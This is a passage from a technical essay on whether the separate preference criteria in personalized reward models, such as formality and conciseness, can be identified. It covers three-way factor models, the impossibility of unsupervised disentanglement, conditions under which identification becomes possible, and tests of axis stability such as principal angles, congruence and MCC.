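$$M_1M_2^+ = V D_1 D_2^{-1} V^+, \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_1M_2^+\,V = V\,D_1D_2^{-1}.$$

Each column of $V$ is thus an eigenvector of $M_1M_2^+$ with eigenvalue $d_{1k}/d_{2k}$. If all these ratios differ, the eigenvectors are unique apart from scale, so the axes are fixed up to order, sign and scale.

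Suppose Ana and Ben judge two pairs whose gaps in formality and conciseness are (1, 1) and (1, 0). For messages to friends, Ana's weights on these two factors are (3, 1) and Ben's are (1, 1). Both give formality twice as much weight in work emails. The table gives their reward gaps.

| | Ana, friends | Ben, friends | Ana, work | Ben, work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with gaps (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
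| Pair with gaps (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

From these eight numbers alone, the analyst can compute

$$M_1M_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}7&3\\6&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1. They list the two pairs' gaps in formality and in conciseness, respectively. The method doesn't need pure users, sparse weights or perpendicular axes, but someone still has to recognize that the function with eigenvalue 2 is formality.

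If both criteria had counted twice as much at work, the matrix would have been twice the identity, and every direction would have been an eigenvector. People who only choose more carefully in one context therefore provide no information about the axes. Ratios that differ only slightly help little, because a small amount of noise can then change the estimated axes substantially. In terms of the true axes, the matrix should have the ratios on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If noise changes one of those zeros to 0.05, the first estimated axis can become $\phi_1 + 0.05\phi_2$ when the ratios are 2 and 1, but $\phi_1 + 0.5\phi_2$ when they are 1.1 and 1.

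People don't have to judge the same pairs in both contexts if a network supplies the same basis functions for both. The developer can fit separate weights for each context and find the matrix that maps a user's weights in one context to their weights in the other. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the weights that pure users would have, even if no such users exist. However, weights estimated from a dozen answers are noisy, so an ordinary regression of one set on the other would give a biased matrix.

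### INDSCAL and Kruskal's condition

Psychologists used the same idea to analyse judgements of similarity. In ordinary multidimensional scaling, an analyst places items on a map so that distances match people's average judgements of how different the items are. The distances stay the same when the map rotates, so its axes are arbitrary. INDSCAL, which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced in 1970, keeps each person's judgements separate. All people share one map, but each stretches or shrinks its axes by personal weights. If $X$ holds the positions of the items, person $u$'s table of inner products is

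$$B_u = X D_u X^\top.$$

People thus play the part that contexts played above, and differences in their weights fix the axes.

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition for uniqueness in three-way data. Let $C$ be the matrix whose entries are the context factors $d_{ck}$. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. The factors are unique up to order and scale if

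$$k_V + k_W + k_C \ge 2K + 2.$$

For eight functions, the Kruskal ranks must sum to at least 18. If $V$ and $W$ each have a Kruskal rank of 8, $C$ needs a Kruskal rank of at least 2, so no two of its columns can be proportional. With two contexts, this means the ratios $d_{1k}/d_{2k}$ must all differ. Eight suitably different contexts could make up for having only two users.

Adding contexts doesn't help if all users weight two criteria in the same proportion. For example, if everyone who values formality twice as much as Ben also values politeness twice as much as he does, two columns of $W$ are proportional and $k_W$ is 1. The other two ranks add up to at most 16, so the condition fails, and the data cannot in fact separate the two functions.

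Ordinary preference data don't have this third dimension. INDSCAL uses a table of item-by-item distances from each person, whereas a reward factorization uses one list of reward gaps per person. Letting users weight shared functions differently is therefore not enough to fix the axes, and the developer needs data from the same people in several contexts.

### When people do more than rescale

The result depends on contexts or people only stretching the axes. IDIOSCAL, a more general version of INDSCAL, allows each person to apply any linear transformation to the shared map, which can mix its dimensions. For two contexts, this means replacing the diagonal $D_c$ with an unrestricted matrix $T_c$:

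$$M_c = V T_c W^\top = (VR^{-1})\,(RT_cR^\top)\,(WR^{-1})^\top.$$

Any mixing matrix $R$ now gives an equally valid solution, and all $K^2$ free parameters return.

The eigenvector method would not reveal that a change of context does more than rescale people's weights. Suppose that at work people double their formality weight and also add their original formality weight to their conciseness weight, so (3, 1) becomes (6, 4). The eigenvalues are still 2 and 1, but the functions the analyst recovers are $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ and $\phi_2$. The same data could come from a population that really judges by those two functions and only rescales them.

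Higashi's D1 and D2 models of individual differences are modern versions of INDSCAL and IDIOSCAL, respectively. For the 1,682 people who arranged faces by similarity, D2 improved on D1 by only 0.002. To test whether the comparison could detect free transformations, which only D2 allows, Higashi simulated people with equally noisy judgements and equally large individual differences that came from such transformations. D2's gain was then 0.009. D1's assumption that people only rescale the axes therefore seems reasonable for that experiment, but in the other face-arrangement experiment D2 improved on D1 by 0.018.

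There is less evidence about whether a person's weights only rescale from one context to another. When the same 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes, those whose weights most opposed the population's in one domain were not especially likely to do so in another (correlations of at most 0.17 in absolute value). But pairs of people with similar tastes in one domain tended to have similar tastes in the others, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46. Higashi fitted a separate model to each domain, so these comparisons can't show whether any particular weight carried over.

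A third context provides a partial check. If every context only rescales the same functions, $M_1M_2^+$ and $M_3M_2^+$ must have the same eigenvectors, apart from noise. Suppose that people's preferences at work change as in the example above, while in a third context the only change is that conciseness counts three times as much as it does with friends. The first matrix then gives $\phi_1+\phi_2$ and $\phi_2$, and the second gives $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. This difference shows that at least one context does more than rescale, but not which one. If both contexts mixed formality and conciseness in the same way, the two matrices would give the same wrong axes.

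## What the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement implies

All the methods so far assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum, so any two equally good fits differ only by a matrix. Some personalized reward models drop this assumption and let a neural network combine a description of the user with the text in any way it can learn. Researchers who work with images have studied this more general case in search of a disentangled representation, in which each learned coordinate responds to one underlying factor of variation, such as an object's position or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2019) proves that such a representation can't be learned from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

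### The theorem

Suppose the world produces an observation $x$, such as an image, in two steps. It first draws a vector $z$ of $d$ unobserved factors, then draws $x$ from a distribution $P(x \mid z)$. The factors are independent and have a density, so $p(z) = \prod_i p_i(z_i)$. If $d > 1$, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the set of possible $z$ to itself with these two properties:

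- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- At almost every point, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, so a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

We can construct a second world whose true factors are $\hat z = f(z)$. It produces an observation by computing $f^{-1}(\hat z)$ and then proceeding as the first world does. Both worlds therefore produce the same observations with the same probabilities. But a representation with one coordinate for each factor of the first world mixes all the factors of the second. A method that uses only the observations cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it must fail in at least one of them.

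A single factor has no others to mix with, and a continuous one-to-one function that preserves its distribution can only leave it unchanged or reverse its order.

### Building the alternative factors

The proof constructs $f$ from three kinds of step:

1. Transform each factor separately into a standard Gaussian variable. To do this, compute the share of the population with a lower value, $F_i(z_i)$, and apply the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, which gives $T_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$.
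2. Multiply the resulting vector by a rotation $A$ that has no zero entries. Independent standard Gaussian variables are still independent standard Gaussians after a rotation.
3. Undo the first step, so that each coordinate gets its original distribution back.

In symbols, $f = T^{-1}\circ A\circ T$. For any number of factors, Locatello and colleagues obtain suitable matrices from reflections of the form $I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector.

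In the earlier example, users' weights on formality and conciseness are spread evenly over a square, each between −1 and 1. For these users, the table compares an ordinary 45-degree rotation, which ICA can detect, with $f$ when $A$ is the same rotation matrix.

| Original weights | Ordinary rotation | The theorem's $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.35, −0.35) | (0.37, −0.37) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.37, 0.37) |
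| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) | (0.66, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.27, 0) | (0.98, 0) |

The ordinary rotation moves the last user outside the range from −1 to 1. The theorem's $f$ bends the plane so that every user stays within that range, and the users still fill the same square evenly. The new coordinates are independent and have a kurtosis of 1.8, like the old ones. Varimax, the L1 norm and every other criterion computed from the distribution of the weights therefore have the same value for both sets of coordinates.

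The angle can even vary from user to user. A Gaussian cloud looks the same if each ring around its centre turns by a different angle, so in the second step an analyst can set the angle to any smooth function of the distance from the centre. The analyst is therefore free to choose a whole function, whereas a mixing matrix for eight factors has only 64 entries. In a linear model, $K$ independent anchor users determine the matrix, but no finite number is enough here, because the angle can be zero at every anchor's distance from the centre and nonzero in between.

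### An older result

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had already shown that ICA has infinitely many solutions if the function that mixes the factors can be anything. Their method works for any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$. Define

$$g(x_1,x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The variable $g$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. An analyst could therefore report $x_1$ and $g$ as the two independent factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since any observed variable could then count as an independent component.

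For preferences, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be users' reward gaps on two pairs of responses. The first "factor" is the gap on the first pair, however many criteria that pair involves, and reversing the order of the pairs gives a different first factor. This construction is a nonlinear version of the triangular convention in factor analysis. If the gaps are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, converting $g$ to a Gaussian variable gives $(x_2-\rho x_1)/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, the residual from regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$, scaled to variance 1.

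Non-Gaussian factors don't help, because an analyst can transform $x_1$ and $g$ separately to give them any distributions the model requires. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem resembles this earlier work. They describe their main contribution as an explicit way to construct two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other.

### Linear and nonlinear reward models

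The theorem does not apply to a reward factorization, because the reward is linear in the user weights, which rules out the theorem's $f$. A factorization usually contains a deep network, but the network only computes the basis reward functions from the text. In the table above, the third user's original weights are the sum of the first two users' weights, so the third user's rewards are also the sum of theirs. After $f$, the first two users' coordinates add up to (0.73, 0), but the third user is at (0.66, 0), so no weighted sum with these new coordinates can give all three users their original rewards.

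Therefore, neither linearity nor the independence and non-Gaussianity of the weights is enough by itself to identify the factors. Linearity excludes nonlinear transformations of the factors, and the condition on the weights then excludes all linear transformations except changes of order, sign and scale.

| Changes that fit equally well if the factors are independent and... | Gaussian | non-Gaussian |
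|---|---|---|
| The reward is linear in the user's factors | Rotations | Order and sign |
| The reward can be any smooth function of them | Rotations and nonlinear maps | Nonlinear maps |

(The table takes each factor's scale as given.)

Variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, belongs in the second row. An encoder network maps some of a user's past choices to a Gaussian distribution over a vector $z$ that describes the user. A second network computes the reward $r(x,y,z)$ from $z$ and a text. This second network can capture preferences that no weighted sum of a few functions can, such as wanting short answers only when they are formal.

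The construction works because the same flexibility lets the reward network undo $f$. If we replace every user's $z$ with $f(z)$ and the network first applies $f^{-1}$, every user assigns the same reward to every text as before. If the model assumes a standard Gaussian distribution for $z$, as most variational autoencoders do, $f$ can simply be a rotation. Assuming heavy-tailed factors instead can fix the axes in a linear model, but not here, because the construction preserves the distribution of any independent factors that have a density.

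Recording who made each choice doesn't solve the problem either, because $f$ changes only the coordinates assigned to each person's reward function, not the function itself. Even with unlimited answers from every user, a developer would know exactly which reward functions exist in the population and how common each is, but not which coordinates to use for them.

Nonlinear models also lose some relationships that are invariant in linear ones. If Ben's weights are the sum of Cleo's and Dan's in one basis of a reward factorization, they are in every basis, but $f$ doesn't preserve sums. It doesn't preserve averages either, so if a developer makes a response for two people by averaging their $z$ vectors, the result can differ between two models that predict every individual choice identically.

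### Users who ignore a criterion completely

The theorem requires the factors to have a density, so it doesn't cover populations where a positive share of users have a weight of exactly zero. Suppose each of two weights is zero for half the users and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest. The users with one nonzero weight lie on two lines. Any smooth alternative with the same distribution must map these lines onto themselves or swap them, because no other line contains so many users. Users with only one nonzero weight therefore still have only one under the alternative, even in a nonlinear model.

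The other users, who have two nonzero weights, fill a square evenly, and an analyst can still rotate these points around its centre at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the angle is 90 degrees at a distance of 0.3 from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at 0.5. The users still fill the square evenly, and nobody near its edges moves. But a user at (0.8, 0.5), who puts more weight on formality, is now at (0.5, 0.8) and seems to put more on conciseness. Exact zeros can thus identify the users who care about only one attribute without identifying how the others balance the two.

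### Twelve thousand image models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the six methods researchers were using at the time could disentangle factors in practice. All six were variational autoencoders, in which an encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over $z$ and a decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of $z$. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and departures from an assumed distribution of $z$. Each method added or modified a penalty to encourage disentanglement.

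The researchers trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven image data sets, which makes 12,600 models. They knew the true factors behind every image, so they could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

| Information used to predict a model's score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Method | 37% |
| Method and penalty strength | 59% |
| Remainder, due to the random seed | 41% |

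"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" concludes that random seeds and penalty strengths seem to matter more than the choice of method. Together they do, but penalty strength adds only 22 percentage points to the explained variance in disentanglement scores, less than the method explains by itself. These shares would also have been different if the researchers had tried a wider or narrower range of strengths. The large effect of the seed is more troubling, because a developer has no principled way to choose a seed in advance.

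The researchers also could not recognize a good run afterwards without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels were not clearly related to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one labelled data set and using them on another. This did at least as well as a random choice 59% of the time when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and 55% of the time when the measure changed too. A developer who trains several nonlinear preference models with equal accuracy would face the same problem and would have no labelled data set to consult.

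The penalties mostly succeeded in making the coordinates of sampled $z$ vectors uncorrelated. But researchers usually take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and the coordinates of the means were often correlated. Independent sampling noise can hide such a correlation. If two coordinates of the mean have a correlation of 0.5 but each accounts for only 20% of the variance of its sampled coordinate, the sampled coordinates have a correlation of 0.1. This could easily happen in a preference model, because a few choices leave a lot of uncertainty about a user.

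These experiments used small networks on mostly synthetic images, so the percentages don't carry over to preference models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight data sets. It reached the same main conclusions and also found systematic differences between the measures of disentanglement, so a high score on one measure isn't enough to show that a representation is disentangled.

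*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2020) stresses that the theorem does not account for any special structure in real data. Some models may recover the true factors because training favours certain solutions over others.

### Why some autoencoders find principal axes

Variational autoencoders sometimes learn coordinates that match recognizable factors, even though a standard Gaussian distribution is unchanged by rotation. In 2019 Michal Rolínek and colleagues traced this to a simplification in the encoder. For each input, most encoders give every coordinate its own variance but assume the errors in different coordinates are uncorrelated. Rotating the coordinates can violate this assumption, so the training loss is lower for some axes than for others.

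A linear decoder shows how this works. Let $d_k$ be the vector of changes in all the outputs when coordinate $k$ increases by 1, and let $\sigma_k^2$ be the encoder's variance for that coordinate. If the loss measures squared error with noise of variance 1, the part that depends on the rotation is

$$\tfrac12\sum_k\Big[\sigma_k^2\big(1+\lVert d_k\rVert^2\big) - \log\sigma_k^2\Big].$$

The best variance is $\sigma_k^2 = 1/(1+\lVert d_k\rVert^2)$. Substituting it leaves a constant plus

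$$\tfrac12\log\prod_k\big(1+\lVert d_k\rVert^2\big).$$

Among all rotations, this is smallest when the vectors $d_k$ are perpendicular. The coordinates then follow the decoder's principal axes. For a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies approximately near each point.

In a preference model, the outputs are a user's reward gaps, and $d_k$ contains the effect of coordinate $k$ on every pair. For small changes, the loss for binary choices behaves like a weighted squared error, so a similar preference for perpendicular effects should appear. Whether this favours meaningful axes depends on the pairs. Consider three data sets in which the effects of formality and conciseness each have a squared length of 9.

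| Dot product of the two effects | Product for formality and conciseness | Product for their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 64 |
| −6 | 100 | 64 |

(Dividing the sum and difference by $\sqrt2$ makes the change of basis a rotation.) In the first data set, the loss is the same for both bases. In the other two, where the more formal response tends to be either more or less concise, training favours the sum and difference over the criteria that people use. The training runs might agree closely on these axes, but only because the same pairs and simplified encoder lead to them each time.

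The assumption that factors have perpendicular effects may be a better one for simple images. Moving a shape horizontally changes an image quite differently from moving it vertically, so a variational autoencoder can find these familiar axes without having any general ability to find meaningful ones.

### Groups whose preferences vary differently

Later theorems show that the factors can be recovered under added assumptions that rule out $f$. One approach uses an auxiliary variable $u$, which the analyst observes alongside the data and which changes the distribution of the factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews these results and explains that time series can play a similar role.

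In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved such a result for a type of variational autoencoder. The factors must be independent for each value of $u$, and their distributions must change enough as $u$ changes. If the factors are Gaussian and both their means and variances vary, the theorem requires at least $2K+1$ values of $u$, or 17 for eight factors. Under some further conditions on the decoder, the data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each factor's scale.

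Differences in group means alone are not enough to identify the factors. Suppose users in two groups have two independent Gaussian weights with variance 1, and the groups differ only in their averages. The weights in each group remain independent with variance 1 after any rotation. But if the second group's variances are 4 and 1, rotating by 45 degrees gives its weights a correlation of −0.6, so only the original axes keep the weights independent in both groups.

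For preferences, $u$ could be a user's country or profession. By this count, Community Alignment's five countries are enough for at most two factors. PRISM's 75 countries are enough for 37, but it has only about 20 people per country on average, too few to estimate the variances well. A user's identity can't serve as $u$ if each user has a fixed $z$, because the factors then don't vary for a given user.

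Independence within groups is probably the hardest condition to meet, since values such as formality and politeness may be correlated even among people from one country. The theorem also assumes continuous observations with additive noise, so a developer would first need accurate estimates of each user's reward gaps.

### Restricting how the factors act

Other results restrict the function from factors to observations. For example, the anchor-feature theorem of Moran and colleagues assumes that some observed features depend on a single factor. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) develops a broader family of conditions on this function and covers part of the earlier work on sparsity. These conditions don't require independent factors, which makes them attractive for preferences.

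Additivity is one of the simplest restrictions. Suppose a user's reward gap on a pair has the form $h_1(z_1) + h_2(z_2)$, with no interaction between the two factors. Rotating the factors by an angle $\theta$ produces an interaction of size

$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\big(h_2''(z_2) - h_1''(z_1)\big).$$

If the functions are linear, every rotation of a reward factorization is also additive. Requiring additivity helps only when the functions curve in different ways, for instance if caring more about conciseness has less and less effect on choices. The data would then favour the true axes over other rotations, but ruling out nonlinear maps takes further conditions.

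Additivity seems plausible for some preferences and wrong for others. It excludes a user who wants short responses only when they are formal, if formality and brevity are separate factors of that user's $z$. Because each of a user's answers is a single binary choice, a developer would need many answers to measure curvature at all. If rewards are almost linear in $z$, the developer would do better to fit a linear model and look for non-Gaussian weights.

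### Local isometry

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes that small changes of equal size in the factors, in any direction, produce changes of equal size in the observation. This condition, called local isometry, means that $J(z)^\top J(z) = I$, where $J(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the observation with respect to the factors. The theorem only requires the condition to hold after rescaling each factor separately and then applying a linear map.

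Their method first groups each observation with its nearest neighbours, finds the principal components within each neighbourhood, and fits the neighbourhoods together. With unlimited data, this recovers the suitably rescaled factors up to a matrix. ICA then finds the matrix if the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian. Local isometry rules out maps that bend the space, as linearity does in a reward factorization.

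Horan and colleagues tested this on eight sets of realistic images from an image generator, each with two factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. For one set of cat images, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder that reconstructed the images well. Across all eight sets, the standard autoencoders did no better than principal components. The tests favoured the method, since the researchers sampled the factors independently from uniform distributions. Still, they show that unsupervised disentanglement is possible when the structure is right.

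A linear reward always satisfies the condition if the pairs are varied enough, because a linear map can make the factors' effects perpendicular and equally large. Horan and colleagues' theorem then reduces to ordinary ICA on the weights. The condition is harder to justify for nonlinear rewards. Any smooth surface has approximately isometric coordinates, but these need not match the factors that people care about.

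The method also needs dense data. Each image set had 3,000 examples for two factors. Covering eight factors equally densely would take $3{,}000^4$ users, or about 80 trillion. The actual requirement may be much lower, but finding a user's nearest neighbours would be difficult with a dozen noisy choices per person.

### A few labels

Labels are probably the most practical addition. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labelling the factors in about 0.01–0.5% of the data was enough to train and recognize disentangled models on seven image data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. The same share of Luo and colleagues' 550,000 comparisons would be 55 to 2,750. A preference model might need more labels, because criteria such as formality are more ambiguous than a shape's position.

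This success is consistent with the point about a finite number of anchors, because a map could still agree with every label and mix the factors everywhere else. But training seems to favour functions that vary smoothly between the labelled points, which is itself an assumption about the model.

Pairs of observations in which only some factors differ can also help, even if the analyst doesn't know the factors' values. "Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" (Locatello et al., 2020) proves that factors are identifiable in one such setting, without direct labels. A developer could create similar pairs by rewriting responses one attribute at a time, but these would only help identify features of the responses. Identifying the factors in a user's $z$ would require pairs in which the user's preferences change, such as when someone wants shorter answers on a phone but otherwise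 has the same preferences. Whether people's preferences often change in such a limited way is an open question.

### Features as causes

The theorem leaves open which of two equally good sets of factors an analyst should want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, suggest a causal criterion. They model the texts in a comparison as a treatment and the choice as its outcome, to answer questions such as how a person's choice would change if the response were more concise.

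We can answer such questions for pairs of texts from the data if three conditions hold: the observed choice is the one the person would make for that pair, the assignment of texts to people is unrelated to their preferences, and every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. The data then determine the differences between rewards.

Because almost no possible texts appear in the data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also assume that texts affect rewards only through a limited set of latent features, and that every combination of these features can occur. If the features are known, predictions can then extend to new texts with familiar combinations. They are cautious about learning the features without labels, and cite the impossibility theorem as one of their reasons. A model trained this way could rely on length or formatting instead of what people value.

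They tested the effect of missing combinations with a simulated user who gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They varied the correlation between the two features in the training data, then tested the model on responses where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
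| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data hardly reveals the problem. If two features with equal variance correlate at 0.9, a model that wrongly weights them equally produces rewards that correlate at 0.99 with the true ones. If the correlation between the features changes to −0.9, the correlation between the model's rewards and the true ones drops to 0.42. The two features correlate at 0.63 in the full data set, so the concern is realistic.

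User identities can make matters worse if people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group that judged responses by helpfulness and another that judged them by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three of their models were just under 55% accurate on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved as the two groups' prompts overlapped more. A model with a shared representation and a separate output for each group did better than one that received the group as an input, and training the representation to hide the group helped further.

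A learned user factor could therefore partly describe what people ask about instead of what they like. In a chat service, experts might see most of the technical answers and also prefer them, and a flexible model could represent both patterns with one coordinate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers assign prompts at random where possible and deliberately vary the features of responses. They add that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may allow identification under weaker conditions.

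## How to test whether a learned axis is stable and deserves its label

Before naming a learned axis, a developer should check that it reappears when the model is retrained on different data. This check doesn't require knowing the true reward functions. It isn't enough to justify a name, though, because an axis can reappear every time and still measure something other than what its name describes.

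### Principal angles between subspaces

Suppose a developer fits the model twice and wants to compare the fits. For each basis reward function from both fits, the developer computes the reward gap between the two responses in each of the same $P$ pairs, preferably new ones. The gaps from the first fit form a $P \times K$ matrix $A$, and those from the second form $B$. Each column holds the gaps for one basis function, and the columns of each matrix span that fit's reward subspace.

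Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any function in one subspace and any function in the other. The second is the smallest angle between functions that are perpendicular to the first two, and so on up to $\theta_K$. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) gives a formula for all of them. If $S$ and $T$ have perpendicular unit columns that span the same spaces as $A$ and $B$, then

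$$\cos\theta_k = s_k(S^\top T),$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th largest singular value. Mixing the columns of $A$ doesn't change the space they span, so the angles are the same in every basis.

For example, suppose the first fit learns formality and conciseness, and the second learns formality and 0.8 times conciseness plus 0.6 times humour. If the three criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, the principal angles are 0 and 37 degrees. It is better to report both angles than their average cosine, which is 0.9 and could be mistaken for close agreement.

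The smallest angle between two subspaces also depends on the number of pairs used to measure it. For two unrelated eight-dimensional subspaces, it is about 80 degrees on 1,000 pairs. On 12 pairs it is zero, because two eight-dimensional subspaces of a twelve-dimensional space must share at least four dimensions.

The functions that achieve the smallest angles are not natural axes. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes that the angles are unique but these functions are not. For example, if two fits agree perfectly, every function in the subspace achieves an angle of zero.

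### Matching axes by order and sign

The usual measure of similarity between two individual axes is the congruence coefficient, which Cyril Burt described in 1948 and which psychologists now name after Ledyard Tucker:

$$c(a,b) = \frac{\sum_m a_m b_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m a_m^2\,\sum_m b_m^2}}.$$

The congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity between two lists of gaps. An ordinary correlation first subtracts the average gap, but that average depends on which response in each pair the developer happened to list first. Swapping the order of a pair reverses the sign of both $a_m$ and $b_m$, which does not change the congruence coefficient.

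Two fits can list the same functions in different orders and with different signs, so the developer has to pair them up first. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does this. As *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) defines it,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|C_{k,\pi(k)}\big|,$$

where $C$ holds the correlations between the two sets of functions and $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing them. For reward gaps, $C$ can hold congruence coefficients instead. A standard assignment algorithm finds the best pairing of eight functions without trying all 40,320.

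An average can again hide weak matches. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that factor-analyses the wording of questionnaire items instead of people's answers. The paper compared five factors found this way with five from human answers and reported a mean congruence of 0.744, which averaged three closer matches and two weak ones. Each factor's best match was chosen separately, so two factors could in principle have matched the same human one. MCC prevents this by pairing factors one to one.

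A common benchmark for the score, based on the judgements of people who use factor analysis, treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and anything above 0.95 as equality. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* calls such cut-offs mostly rules of thumb, and warns that significance tests can accept values below 0.80 even when the factors are known to differ. Even 0.95 is fairly loose for labelling. It allows an angle of 18 degrees, so an axis that matches formality this well can still have a correlation of 0.31 with a criterion unrelated to formality.

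These benchmarks also don't adjust for $K$. If two fits find the same plane but their perpendicular axes point in unrelated directions, the average matched score is 0.90, and it exceeds 0.95 about 40% of the time. With eight functions, the average is at most 0.65. A developer can find the right baseline by randomly rotating one fit's axes many times and recording the matched score each time.

### The score after the best rotation

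Next, the developer rotates one set of axes onto the other and measures how much the match improves. Finding the rotation $Q$ that minimizes $\lVert AQ - B\rVert_F^2$ is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *Frequency-domain alignment of heterogeneous, multidimensional separations data through complex orthogonal Procrustes analysis* (2025), which aligns chemical measurements this way, gives the standard solution. In the notation used here, it is $Q = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$.

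If the columns of both matrices are perpendicular unit vectors, the average congruence after this rotation equals the average cosine of the principal angles. The rotated score therefore measures how well the subspaces agree, and the difference between it and the matched score shows how much of the disagreement comes from the axes alone. The table gives four possible outcomes when the first fit has learned formality ($\phi_1$) and conciseness ($\phi_2$). In all four, formality, conciseness and humour are assumed to be uncorrelated and equally variable.

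| Functions in the second fit | Cosines of principal angles | Matched score | Score after best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\phi_2$ and $\phi_1$ | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, rotated by 30° | 1, 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| $\phi_1$ and humour | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $(\phi_1+\phi_2)/\sqrt2$ and humour | 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the subspace replicates but the axes do not. A small difference doesn't by itself show that the axes are stable. In the third row, the difference is small because the second fit has lost conciseness altogether, so rotation can't recover it. That row also contains a good formality axis, which is a reason to report the match for each axis separately.

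If the model allows any mixing matrix, not just rotations, the developer should fit a general linear map before computing the second score. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) calls the score strong MCC when no map is fitted and weak MCC when one is. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) computed both MCCs for networks that score an image and a condition by a dot product, much as a reward factorization scores a text and a user. They trained each model from 20 random starting points on each of three image data sets. Their model was more consistent than one that ignored the condition, both with and without the linear map. They note that consistency up to a linear map may be enough for classification, but some uses need the individual coordinates.

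### High scores for the wrong reasons

A matched score can be high even when the axes are mixed. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common measures on representations they had built themselves, so they knew the right answer. They found three problems with MCC.

Correlation between the true factors can raise the matched score even when the mixing stays the same. Suppose one fit learns formality, $\phi_1$, and conciseness, $\phi_2$, while the other learns $\phi_1 + 0.5\phi_2$ and $0.5\phi_1 + \phi_2$. The matched score is 0.89 if formality and conciseness are uncorrelated, and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, a fully mixed representation scored 0.97. Regressing each function in one fit on all the functions in the other shows the mixing directly. Here, regressing the second fit's functions on the first's gives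 coefficients of 1 and 0.5 whatever the correlation.

MCC also doesn't penalize missing factors, because it scores only the matched pairs. A representation that kept only one of ten factors still got a perfect score. Developers should use the same $K$ in both fits or count unmatched functions as zeros.

Lastly, the highest of many chance correlations can be large. When the number of learned coordinates was half the number of samples, noise scored 0.83. The chance score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples. For eight functions, this is 0.06 when they are compared on 1,000 pairs and 0.39 when their weights are compared across 28 users. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a random representation next to that of the learned one.

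### What to change between fits

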